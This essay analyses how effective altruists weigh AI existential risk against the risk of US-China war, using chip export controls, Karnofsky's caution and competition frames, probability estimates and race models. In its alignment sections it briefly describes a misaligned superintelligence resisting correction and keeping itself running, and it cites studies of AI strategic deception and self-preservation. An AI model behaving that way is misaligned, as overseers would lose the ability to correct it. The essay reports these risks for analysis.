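# Reducing risk from AI without raising the risk of great-power war: the trade-offs debated in effective altruism

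## Two goals of effective altruism and how they can conflict

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find the best ways of doing good and put them into practice. Many of them want to prevent an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Many also want to prevent a war between great powers, above all the United States and China. Sometimes a measure that reduces the risk from AI makes such a war more likely.

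Export controls on computer chips show how the two goals can conflict. In October 2022 the US government barred companies such as Nvidia from selling their high-end AI chips to China, a policy that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). Training the most capable AI takes many of these chips, so a country that cannot buy them will probably build dangerous systems later, if it builds them at all. The controls therefore seem to improve safety, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and a rule meant to hold back Chinese technology gives Chinese leaders a reason to distrust Washington and to spend more on catching up. Someone who cares about both dangers has to work out which effect is larger, and there is no obvious way to measure either.

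### What effective altruists fear from AI

The introduction *Effective altruism in depth* describes a movement with tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries and projects that range from malaria nets to research on AI. Two of its principles bear on the chip case. The first is impartiality, which means that a benefit to an American counts for no more than the same benefit to a Chinese person. National advantage is therefore not a goal in itself, though it might be a means to one. The second is the recognition of trade-offs, which in the introduction means that money and time spent on one cause are not available for another. The chip rule poses a harder trade-off because helping one cause may damage the other, and a bigger budget for both would not fix that.

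Much of the concern about AI comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists' central term, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined it as a risk that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability), because the whole future is at stake. This is why people in the movement debate at length policies that might change the odds by a fraction of a percentage point.

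People can want to avoid another Second World War without being longtermists. But longtermists who compare war with AI ask a narrower question, whether a war could end civilisation or permanently cripple it, or make another event that would do so more likely. This is a high bar. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

AI meets this standard because of the alignment problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned to some party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the mathematical objective that developers use in training often captures only part of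 what they want. For instance, they may train a model to predict the next word when they want accurate and helpful answers.

In a weak AI system, misalignment produces bad answers. The fear concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. Whatever goal such a system has, it will probably achieve more of it by acquiring resources, keeping itself running and resisting interference, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from correcting it. *Effective altruism in depth* compares the control humans would then have over their future to the control chimpanzees now have over theirs. Uuk and colleagues point out that developers might still control a misaligned system with enough safety measures, so misalignment does not guarantee this result, but it does remove the main reason to expect things to go well.

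### Why tension between great powers counts as a danger

A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London, Brian Tse made the case for worrying about such states. Tse compared great-power conflict to tobacco. Smoking is a risk factor that leads to death in many ways, including lung cancer, and conflict between great powers could likewise lead to extinction in many ways. One obvious way is nuclear war followed by mass starvation. Less obviously, states at war or close to it develop technology faster and accept more risk to have it first. If they treat advanced AI this way, they may give up safety research for speed.

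Tse's historical example was India, which started a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. This is decent evidence that rivalry speeds up weapons development, but weaker evidence that rivals cut corners on safety, which is the step in the argument that matters most for AI.

Tse also argued that new technologies can bring about more conflict, just as a lower tobacco tax leads to more smoking. AI can therefore be both a cause of conflict and a danger that conflict makes worse. Stephen Clare describes the same loop in *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In his account, countries that expect AI to give them an advantage over rivals appear to have an incentive to race for it, the race worsens relations, and worse relations make it harder to reduce the dangers of AI together.

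Tension between great powers can be dangerous even without a war. Clare asks readers to imagine a "tension metre" that measures hostility between great powers, and to consider how much more they would worry about the coming decades if it read high. Tension was high during the Cold War, and although the superpowers never fought each other directly, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the treaty against them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Decision-makers were also more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. Great-power tension is therefore called a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of many catastrophes without having to be one itself.

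The size of the effect is uncertain. Clare built a numerical model of how conflict could lead to catastrophe in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, an earlier post under a pseudonym (poppinfresh, 2022), but he left out tension short of war because he was too unsure how it works. Tension might even lower some risks. Countries that distrust each other adopt different policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake, and they may invest more in defences that also help against accidents.

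Reducing the risk of war is not always best for the long term. Clare notes that if the rise of fascism was inevitable, more British and American military spending before the Second World War looks good for the long term, even if it made the war more likely. A government that cares about the future and disarms alone to ease tension might reduce the chance of war but raise the chance that a worse power would win one.

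### The caution frame and the competition frame

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this disagreement its most useful vocabulary. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, supposed that this century would bring AI able to automate scientific and technological progress, and with it an explosion of further inventions. He then ranked the ways such a transition could go, from worst to best:

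1. Misaligned AI. The systems have objectives of their own, spread through space in pursuit of them, and push humans aside or drive them extinct.
2. "Adversarial Technological Maturity". AI does what people want, but AIs and digital people (minds that run on computers) can copy themselves without limit, so rival countries rush to multiply and expand before the others do, or go to war. One regime might end up in permanent control.
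3. Negotiation and governance. Countries plan ahead and agree on limits, for instance on how many digital people each may create and in what region of space.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what sort of future they want.

Karnofsky generally ranked misaligned AI as the greater danger, but he allowed that a contest that hands power to people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse.

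Anyone who accepts roughly this ranking has a reason to adopt what Karnofsky called the caution frame, which favors slowing down and building trust because the two worst outcomes both come from haste and hostility. He suggested resisting hawkish foreign policy, discouraging governments and investors from putting a lot of money into AI research, and creating an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which bring people together to reduce the risk of military conflict.

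People who take the competition frame worry instead about who will be making the decisions when the explosion comes. If the first country to build such AI gets to decide what happens next, it matters a great deal whether its government is authoritarian and whether it understands the risks. They therefore want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries and faster progress at companies whose leaders they trust, and they often favour an adversarial foreign policy. Much of this looks harmful to people who take the caution frame, and the reverse is also true, so two people with identical values could spend their careers undoing each other's work.

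Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected most people to overrate competition, for reasons mostly unrelated to its merits. He thought people find it more stirring to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to help everyone avoid a bad outcome that nobody intends, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up an AI company is also more lucrative and exciting than urging restraint. And misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, while the fear of falling behind a frightening rival is easy to feel.

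This has held up rather well as a forecast about governments. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable humans at most intellectual tasks), and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread American belief that a race with China is already under way. The popularity of the competition frame doesn't show that it is wrong.

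The caution and competition frames also overlap, as Karnofsky conceded. Someone who cares only about caution might still want one country to move fast now, so that it gets far enough ahead to take its time later and make sure its AI is aligned. A year later, in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he described the same problem for developers, who may cause the catastrophe if they move too fast, or let someone less cautious cause it if they move too slowly. This overlap makes the chip rule awkward. A cautious person should like that it slows AI down in one country but dislike that it does so through a hostile act. Whether the rule counts as caution or competition depends on how the leading country uses the time.

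### How hard is alignment?

Karnofsky thought the choice between the frames depended largely on how hard alignment is, which is an open question. If aligning a superintelligence is easy, whoever builds one first will probably get what they want from it, so it matters most who that is. If alignment is very hard, the winner gets nothing, and the greatest need is for more time. The blog essay *AI as a trojan horse race* compares the situation to several cities each hauling a giant wooden horse through the gates, when nobody knows which horses hold treasure and which hold enemy soldiers. In that situation, the fact that other cities are hauling in horses is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

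Specialists disagreed in 2021 about how great the danger from AI was. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

Experiments have not settled the disagreement over how hard alignment is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems show the properties that would let them escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which grades the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Most of the studies that found worrying behaviour used artificial settings, and nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and AI has advanced well beyond them since. People who think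 alignment is easy and people who think it is nearly impossible could both read the review without changing their minds.

Even if everyone agreed that alignment is very hard, they would disagree about the chip rule as sharply as before. Some would try to buy time through an agreement with China, and others by getting far ahead of it. Their dispute would be political, about whether China would keep a deal and whether the United States would really slow down once it had a lead. If alignment were easy, the danger of war would be unchanged, and Karnofsky's second-worst outcome would still be possible.

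### Questions to ask of any measure

Four questions will reveal most of these disagreements, whether the measure is a chip rule, a treaty or a programme of talks.

1. How large is each risk to begin with? Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% from AI and 1% from war. A measure that cuts the first by a twentieth and raises the second by half achieves nothing, since each change is half a percentage point. With a smaller risk from AI, the same measure does harm.

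2. How does the measure act on each risk, step by step? Tension counts twice here. It raises the chance of war, and it may also make AI developers less careful, so a measure that worsens relations can lose part of the very safety it was meant to buy. In the example above that would turn a draw into a loss.

3. How will the other side respond? Two states that each want only to be safe can still frighten one another into an arms race, because each sees the other's precautions as preparations for attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Trade can work in a similar way. Tse drew on a theory that commerce keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that leaders who foresee being cut off may prefer war now to submission later. The starting point matters too. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in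 which case a measure that assumes a race might help to start one.

4. Can anyone reverse it? A government can repeal an export rule quickly, but it cannot recall chips that its companies have already sold, or close the factories that a rival built in the meantime to replace its imports. With so much uncertainty about the first three answers, a measure that its authors can undo deserves some preference. There is a catch, which is that a rival who expects a government to drop a measure soon has little reason to change course because of it.

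## Putting the risk from AI and the risk from war on one scale

Comparing the two dangers has to start with how likely each one is, and nobody has good numbers for either. For war, most of the figures that effective altruists use come from Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict, an earlier report for donors, and several forum posts. Because these figures share one person's assumptions, their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. For AI, surveys have collected estimates from many people, but some of those estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

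### How likely is another great-power war?

Clare starts from the historical rate of "general wars", which drew in most of the great powers and killed soldiers on a huge scale. There have been about two a century over the past 500 years. If that rate still holds, the chance of such a war is 2% a year. The chance of avoiding one from 2023 to 2100 is then 0.98^77, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one is nearly 80%.

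This assumes that nothing important has changed since about 1500, which is hard to believe. Nuclear weapons have made war between their owners close to suicidal, and trade has made it more expensive. The great powers have gone about 80 years without another world war. But a constant 2% risk each year would produce a peace that long about one time in five, so this one could be luck.

Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, combined the two views using Bayes' rule. He called them "constant risk" and "durable peace", and assumed that the yearly risk was 80% lower under durable peace, at 0.4%. He tried to imagine how plausible he would find each view if he did not know how long the peace had lasted, and settled on 65% for constant risk and 35% for durable peace. The probability of 77 years without a great-power war is 21% under constant risk and 73% under durable peace. Updating on that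 evidence roughly reverses his starting credences, to 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace. The chance of war over the next 77 years is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace, which gives a weighted average of 45%.

The calculation is correct, but its inputs are uncertain. The 80% reduction is a guess. Clare also admitted that it is hard to judge the arguments for a lasting peace while pretending not to know that peace has lasted. When he gave constant risk a starting probability of 80%, the answer rose to 55%, and when he used 40%, it fell to 35%. Five forecasters who discussed the post together arrived at 23.5%. Twelve days before he published the 45% figure, Clare gave a best guess of about 35% in the post he signed poppinfresh.

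If the yearly risk is constant, 45% by 2100 means about 22% by 2050. The profile's headline figure is higher, roughly one in three by 2050, because it includes smaller wars. It covers any conflict that kills at least 1,000 soldiers in a year and has at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side, such as a bloody border war between China and India. Clare thinks a third world war is much less likely than one in three.

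The confusion arises easily because Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, the earlier report for donors, also gives a figure of one in three, but for the chance of a war at least on the scale of World War II over about 100 years. By early 2022 Clare had lowered his estimate for a war deadlier than World War II to about 10% by 2100.

The profile also cites 2023 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions. They gave a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, and a 20% chance of a world war with more than ten million deaths before 2050. Both fit Clare's numbers reasonably well.

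Newer evidence is more pessimistic but harder to use. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues surveyed nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in November and December 2025. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 41.2% expected another world war within ten years. Semafor reported that 70% predicted a conflict over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, up from 65% a year earlier.

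These figures are the shares of respondents who answered yes, not probabilities. If every expert in the survey put the chance of a world war at 40%, all of them should have answered no, and the share would have been zero. Nearly half of the respondents were also American. The rise from 65% to 70% is some evidence that specialists have become more worried since Clare made his estimates, but it can't be used to work out how much those estimates should change.

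### How likely is such a war to be existential?

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. In the standard dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average is 334,000, mainly because World War II killed almost 17 million. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to these data. Under a power law, larger wars are steadily less likely, but the chance never reaches zero, so the curve allows for wars far larger than any that have happened. If the curve is extended to the world's whole population, any new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everybody. A war starts about every two years, so 50 wars in a century would add up to a 1.5% chance of extinction.

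Clare thinks this figure is too high, although some of his reasons for distrusting it point the other way. The data include wars fought with cannons and horses, which are a poor guide to modern ones, and they count only soldiers' deaths. Both problems probably make the figure too low. If one civilian dies for every soldier, a war with about four billion battle deaths would kill everyone.

However, a war that killed everybody would have to be over a hundred times the size of World War II, and nobody knows whether the power law fitted to war deaths holds that far out. A conventional war that size would be logistically hopeless, and almost any leader would want to stop before killing everyone. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, also looked at seven analyses that fitted a power law to war deaths and found that only two had checked other curves. In both, some alternatives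 fitted about as well, and most such alternatives give gigantic wars a much lower probability.

In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo showed that the estimated extinction risk depends heavily on the choice of curve. He fitted 111 types of curve to data on the yearly share of the world's population killed in battle. A power law gave a risk of about 0.012% a year, almost exactly what Clare's method had given. Grilo instead used the median of all the results, about one in 16 trillion a year.

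Clare replied that his own earlier estimates had been too high but that Grilo's was far too low. He pointed out that the world has some 12,000 nuclear warheads and that a nuclear-armed state was fighting Ukraine, a Western-backed neighbour. He also objected that anyone who starts from such a low estimate would need absurdly strong evidence to take the danger seriously. Grilo answered that his estimate was based only on past wars and was not his final view.

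Part of their dispute is about how to average the risk estimates. A median ignores a few alarming results, no matter how high they are. In one of Grilo's examples, 33 curves give practically no risk and a 34th gives 0.0219% a year. The mean of all 34 is about 0.0006%, tens of millions of times higher than any of the 33. Grilo thinks this lets one bad model determine the whole estimate. But if the alarming curve really has a 1 in 34 chance of being right, the mean is the correct answer. Nobody knows whether that curve deserves that much weight, ten times more, or almost none.

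Clare's other method adds up the risks from different types of weapons instead of using curves. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next 100 years, and Clare attributes half of that, 0.005%, to a major conflict that escalates. He assumes the same risk from each of biological weapons, AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional war. The total is 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

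Clare takes this as the low end and a discounted version of Braumoeller's result as the high end, and puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at between 0.025% and 1%. He doubles both figures to allow for wars that leave survivors but set civilisation on a permanently worse course, which gives a final range of 0.05% to 2%. The doubling is little more than a guess, because the long-run effects of a war are hard to predict. World War II, for example, was followed by a wave of democracy. Still, by giving a range whose top is forty times its bottom, Clare at least acknowledges how little anyone knows.

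### Five routes from tension to catastrophe

The range of 0.05% to 2% covers only the harm that a war does directly. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, considered a wider question, namely how tension between great powers might lead to an existential catastrophe whether or not they fight. It described five pathways:

1. Failed cooperation. Hostile states do not manage to deal together with a danger, such as a pandemic, that they could otherwise have reduced.
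2. Technological disaster. Rivals rush to develop dangerous technologies, which then cause a catastrophe by accident or by design.
3. Nuclear war.
4. Totalitarian lock-in. One power wins a war so completely that it can impose its rule on the world for good.
5. War followed by another disaster. Humanity survives the war but is too weak to survive what comes next.

Founders Pledge notes that failed cooperation and technological disaster can both happen without anybody launching a missile. It assigned a probability to each step of each pathway, and these two pathways accounted for most of the risk.

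The model that Clare later published as poppinfresh shows why the other pathways contribute so little. For lock-in, he gave a 1% chance that a war ends in a worldwide totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a takeover is permanent, for a combined chance of one in 10,000. He guessed about the same chance for a follow-up disaster. For nuclear war, he thought even a large exchange had perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, in which global cooling would ruin harvests.

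New weapons have no such bottleneck. Clare thought great powers would more likely than not develop transformative ones this century. He put the chance that someone then uses them at 30% to 70% if there is a great-power war, and at 5% to 30% if there isn't. He put the chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5% to 25% with a war and 0.1% to 15% without one. More than 99% of the total risk in his model came from this pathway.

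That percentage is less reliable than it seems. The later model leaves out failed cooperation, so new technology accounts for 99% of what remains. Founders Pledge included cooperation, but it adjusted its model to agree with the few earlier estimates, so the model doesn't independently confirm them. Several academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" his approach because it has no feedback loops. For example, a new weapon can raise tension, which can speed up development of the next weapon.

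But the general finding is plausible and matters a great deal for measures such as the chip controls. If hostility between great powers is dangerous mainly because of how it affects new technology, then much of its harm will take the form of a higher risk from AI, and someone who looks only at the chance of war will miss it.

### How likely is a catastrophe from AI?

The most useful recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers forecasting questions about AI every few months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They gave estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by then matches or surpasses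 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress was slow, and 5% and 10% if it was rapid. With rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Less worried forecasters often expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything so large could happen.

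Combining the two scenarios into one number requires deciding how likely each is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives a figure of 23% for rapid progress, which is the share of the panel that the average expert expected to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. The figure is easy to mistake for the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the difference. Weighting the two scenarios equally gives 6% by 2100, but nothing in the survey supports equal weights either.

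Medians also don't show how much people disagree. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, although that record comes from questions whose answers were known much sooner.

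People who lead work on existential risk are even more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 of them estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future by 2100, from any cause. Their median estimate was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is tiny rarely go into this work, so this group was likely to give high numbers.

A 2023 survey often comes up in these debates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, thousands of researchers who develop AI gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% on one wording of the question. The survey is still decent evidence that concern extends well beyond effective altruism, but AI has changed so much since then that it is a poor guide to what those researchers would say now.

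### The break-even rule

Suppose a government is considering a measure that should make AI safer but will annoy a rival. The measure lowers total existential risk if

**direct cut in AI risk > (added chance of war × chance that such a war is existential) + AI risk added by tension**

All the terms cover the same period, say, until 2100. The left side is the benefit the measure's supporters hope for. The right side has one term for the harm from war and another for the harm that tension does to AI safety even if there is no war.

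Clare's figures allow a rough estimate of the existential risk from war. If a major war has a 45% chance of happening by 2100, and the chance that war ruins the long-run future is between 0.05% and 2%, then a given major war has about a 0.11% to 4.4% chance of being existential (0.05/45 to 2/45). If the measure raised the chance of war by two percentage points, from 45% to 47%, that would be terrible, but it would add only about 0.002 to 0.09 percentage points of existential risk, or between 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 1,100.

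Suppose that the risk from AI is 10% and that increased tension raises it by a tenth, to 11%. That increase of one percentage point is at least 11 times the added risk of war, and perhaps 450 times. To reduce the total risk whichever of Clare's numbers we use, the measure would have to cut the risk from AI directly by about 1.1 points.

The answer depends on the size of the AI risk. The table still assumes two added points of war risk. It shows what fraction of the AI risk the measure must remove to break even, first if tension has no effect on AI safety and then if tension raises the AI risk by a tenth.

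| Risk from AI by 2100 | Cut needed to offset war alone | Cut needed to offset war and tension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptics) | 2% to 74% | 12% to 84% |
| 2% (slow progress) | 0.1% to 4.4% | 10.1% to 14.4% |
| 10% (rapid progress) | 0.02% to 0.9% | 10.0% to 10.9% |
| 20% (the worried specialists) | 0.01% to 0.4% | 10.0% to 10.4% |

If the risk from AI is as low as sceptics think, a measure that raises the risk of war might have to remove most of the AI risk to be worthwhile, and no plausible measure does that. For somebody who puts the risk from AI at a few percent or more, the main question is whether the measure makes AI safer by more than the resulting hostility makes it more dangerous.

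The results are only good to within an order of magnitude, because the inputs aren't strictly comparable. Clare's 45% is the chance of a major war between great powers, whereas his 0.05% to 2% covers wars of any kind. The figures for slow and rapid progress count catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity, which humanity could survive, and leave out a permanent AI takeover that kills few people. The other two rows are for existential catastrophe. The forecasters also made their estimates years apart, so "by 2100" covers a longer period for some than for others.

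A war provoked by a dispute over AI could be worse than the average major war. It would probably involve the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and it might happen just as new AI weapons became available. This justifies trying a higher number for the chance that such a war would be existential. If that chance were 20%, two added points of war risk would raise existential risk by 0.4 points, which is no longer trivial but is still less than half of the increase assumed for tension.

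A war would also make countries far more hostile to each other, so part of its harm should be counted under tension. For example, if a war doubled a 10% risk from AI, two added percentage points of war risk would also add 0.2 points to the risk from AI. But one must avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, once as a war in which someone loses control of an AI weapon and again as an AI disaster that the war caused.

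### Counting deaths instead

On a scale of existential risk, a war that killed a billion people would count for almost nothing if humanity eventually recovered, as Clare guesses it would. Many people find that hard to accept, and they can instead compare the risks from AI and war by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability.

In the example above, one added percentage point of AI risk means 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills all eight billion people. World War II killed about 66 million people, so two added points of risk of a war with that death toll mean 1.3 million expected deaths. If the war instead killed the same share of people as World War II, about 3%, it would kill 240 million today, and the expected deaths would be 4.8 million. For a nuclear war that kills two billion, they would be 40 million. Tension still accounts for more expected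 deaths than war, but by a factor of between 2 and 60 instead of 11 to 450.

The comparison can reverse, depending on how many people an AI catastrophe kills. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the LEAP survey, one added percentage point of AI risk adds 8 million expected deaths. Two added points of risk of a nuclear war that kills two billion people add 40 million, five times as many.

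So the same measure can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might cut the risk from AI directly by 1.5 points, while tension adds one point back and the chance of war rises by two points as before. Total existential risk would fall by at least 0.4 points, which a longtermist would consider an excellent result. But if an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, and the war would kill the same share of the population as World War II, the measure would prevent 4 million expected deaths from AI and cause 4.8 million from war, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today should reject it.

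People who discount the future, giving less weight to more distant harms, have another reason to put more weight on war. At a rate of 3% a year, a death 25 years from now counts for a little under half as much as one today. Discounting therefore makes a measure look worse if it raises the chance of war soon and reduces a danger from AI that peaks decades later. It has the opposite effect for someone who expects the danger from AI within a few years, so views about how fast AI will advance may matter more than the discount rate.

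Estimates based on counting deaths also depend heavily on extreme cases. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated that wars become about three times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. Ten times the deaths at a third of the frequency means that each step up in size contributes more than three times as many expected deaths as the one below it. If that pattern continues, most of the expected deaths come from the largest possible wars, for which there is no record. Clare allows that the drop in frequency might be anything from twofold to tenfold for the very largest wars, and at tenfold every step contributes equally.

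### What such guesses can settle

These calculations do settle some arguments. For example, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% might oppose a measure because it could start a war that ends humanity. On Clare's numbers, the danger of war could match the one percentage point of risk assumed to come from tension only if the measure raised the chance of war by more than 22 percentage points, or if a major war had about a 50% chance of being existential. Hardly anybody believes that either is true. The same person would have a much better argument if they said that a hostile race will make AI developers careless, or that a war would kill millions of people.

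The guesses don't show how much harm tension does, which is the most important number in the calculation and the one with the least evidence behind it. The tenth used in the example is invented. There are good reasons to think that rivalry makes developers less careful, but no survey or dataset measures the effect as a percentage.

Researchers can't learn the missing numbers from experience either. If a measure raised the chance of a major war this century from 45% to 47%, later events wouldn't reveal the increase. Even a war wouldn't settle a disagreement about the measure's effect, because people could still disagree about what caused the war.

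It is often more useful to use the rule to work out how much added risk from AI would cancel a measure's benefit. Suppose a measure's supporters claim that it will cut a 10% risk from AI by a twentieth, or half a percentage point, and critics persuade them that it adds two percentage points to the chance of war. The added war risk offsets at most 0.09 points of the benefit. The measure therefore fails if tension raises the risk from AI by more than about 4% to 5% of its current level. Nobody can measure that effect either, but people who know the companies and governments involved can at least argue about whether the measure would make AI developers 5% more likely to cause a catastrophe.

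## How rivalry changes the care taken in building AI

Applying the break-even rule requires an estimate of how much less careful AI developers become when their governments grow more hostile to each other. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this instead of measuring it. In these models, each side in a race decides how much safety to give up for speed. The percentages they produce aren't reliable, but the models are useful for seeing what the answer depends on. One of the surprising results is that a bigger lead can make a race more dangerous.

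### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in a journal in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

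A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins and its AI works, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader picks a safety level, s. The trailing team can overtake only by setting its own safety slightly below s − lead, so it compares two payoffs:

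- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − lead, and that is also its expected payoff.
- If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the trailing team expects s × (1 − enmity).

Overtaking pays only when s × enmity is greater than the lead. The leader therefore keeps s just low enough to make overtaking pointless, and no lower, since that would add danger for nothing. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the result is the one that Armstrong and colleagues give:

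**leader's safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)**

A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If doing so would save a team ten months, a two-month lead counts as 0.2. The table starts from a lead of 0.2 and shows what happens when a measure changes the lead, the enmity or both.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
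| Before the measure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Same lead, enmity doubles | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity by a fifth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both double | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

A measure that increases both the lead and the enmity between rivals can therefore make the leader either more or less careful. The leader takes more care only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. If the lead is already larger than the enmity, the leader is taking full precautions, and widening the lead does not increase them.

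Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but in their derivation the trailing team's enmity is what limits the leader's safety. As long as the United States is ahead and wants to stay there, the important question about chip controls is how much more China minds losing because of them.

The formula also suggests that tension could add much more to the risk from AI than the one percentage point in the break-even examples. When the leader's lead is 0.45 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%. If enmity rises by a tenth, the chance of disaster rises to 18%. If the lead grows by a tenth instead, it falls to 1%. These large swings come partly from the model's unrealistic assumption that the tiniest advantage decides the race for certain. Nobody knows how to tell whether a chip ban raises enmity by a tenth or doubles it.

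### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the race partly a matter of luck, so a state with a higher score is more likely to win but might still lose. They call the strength of the link between score and winning "decisiveness". When decisiveness is very low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both sides take full precautions. As decisiveness increases without limit, their model approaches the formula above. Between these extremes, greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous.

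Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will be most tempted to cut corners once they are confident they know how to build superintelligence, which would be late in development, when mistakes would do the most harm.

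Knowing more about capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. One example uses the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If enmity is 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and 67% when each team knows only its own or both know everything. If enmity is 0.5, the chance is zero when they know nothing, 56% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when both know everything. In this example, openness about the rival's progress lowers the risk for moderately hostile teams but does not change it for bitter enemies.

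Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why learning about a rival's progress can make states either more or less careful. Two states that learn they are far apart can relax, whereas two that learn they are nearly level have the strongest reason to drop their precautions. In their model, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. They apply this reasoning to the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik had a similar effect, but in that case it correctly showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead.

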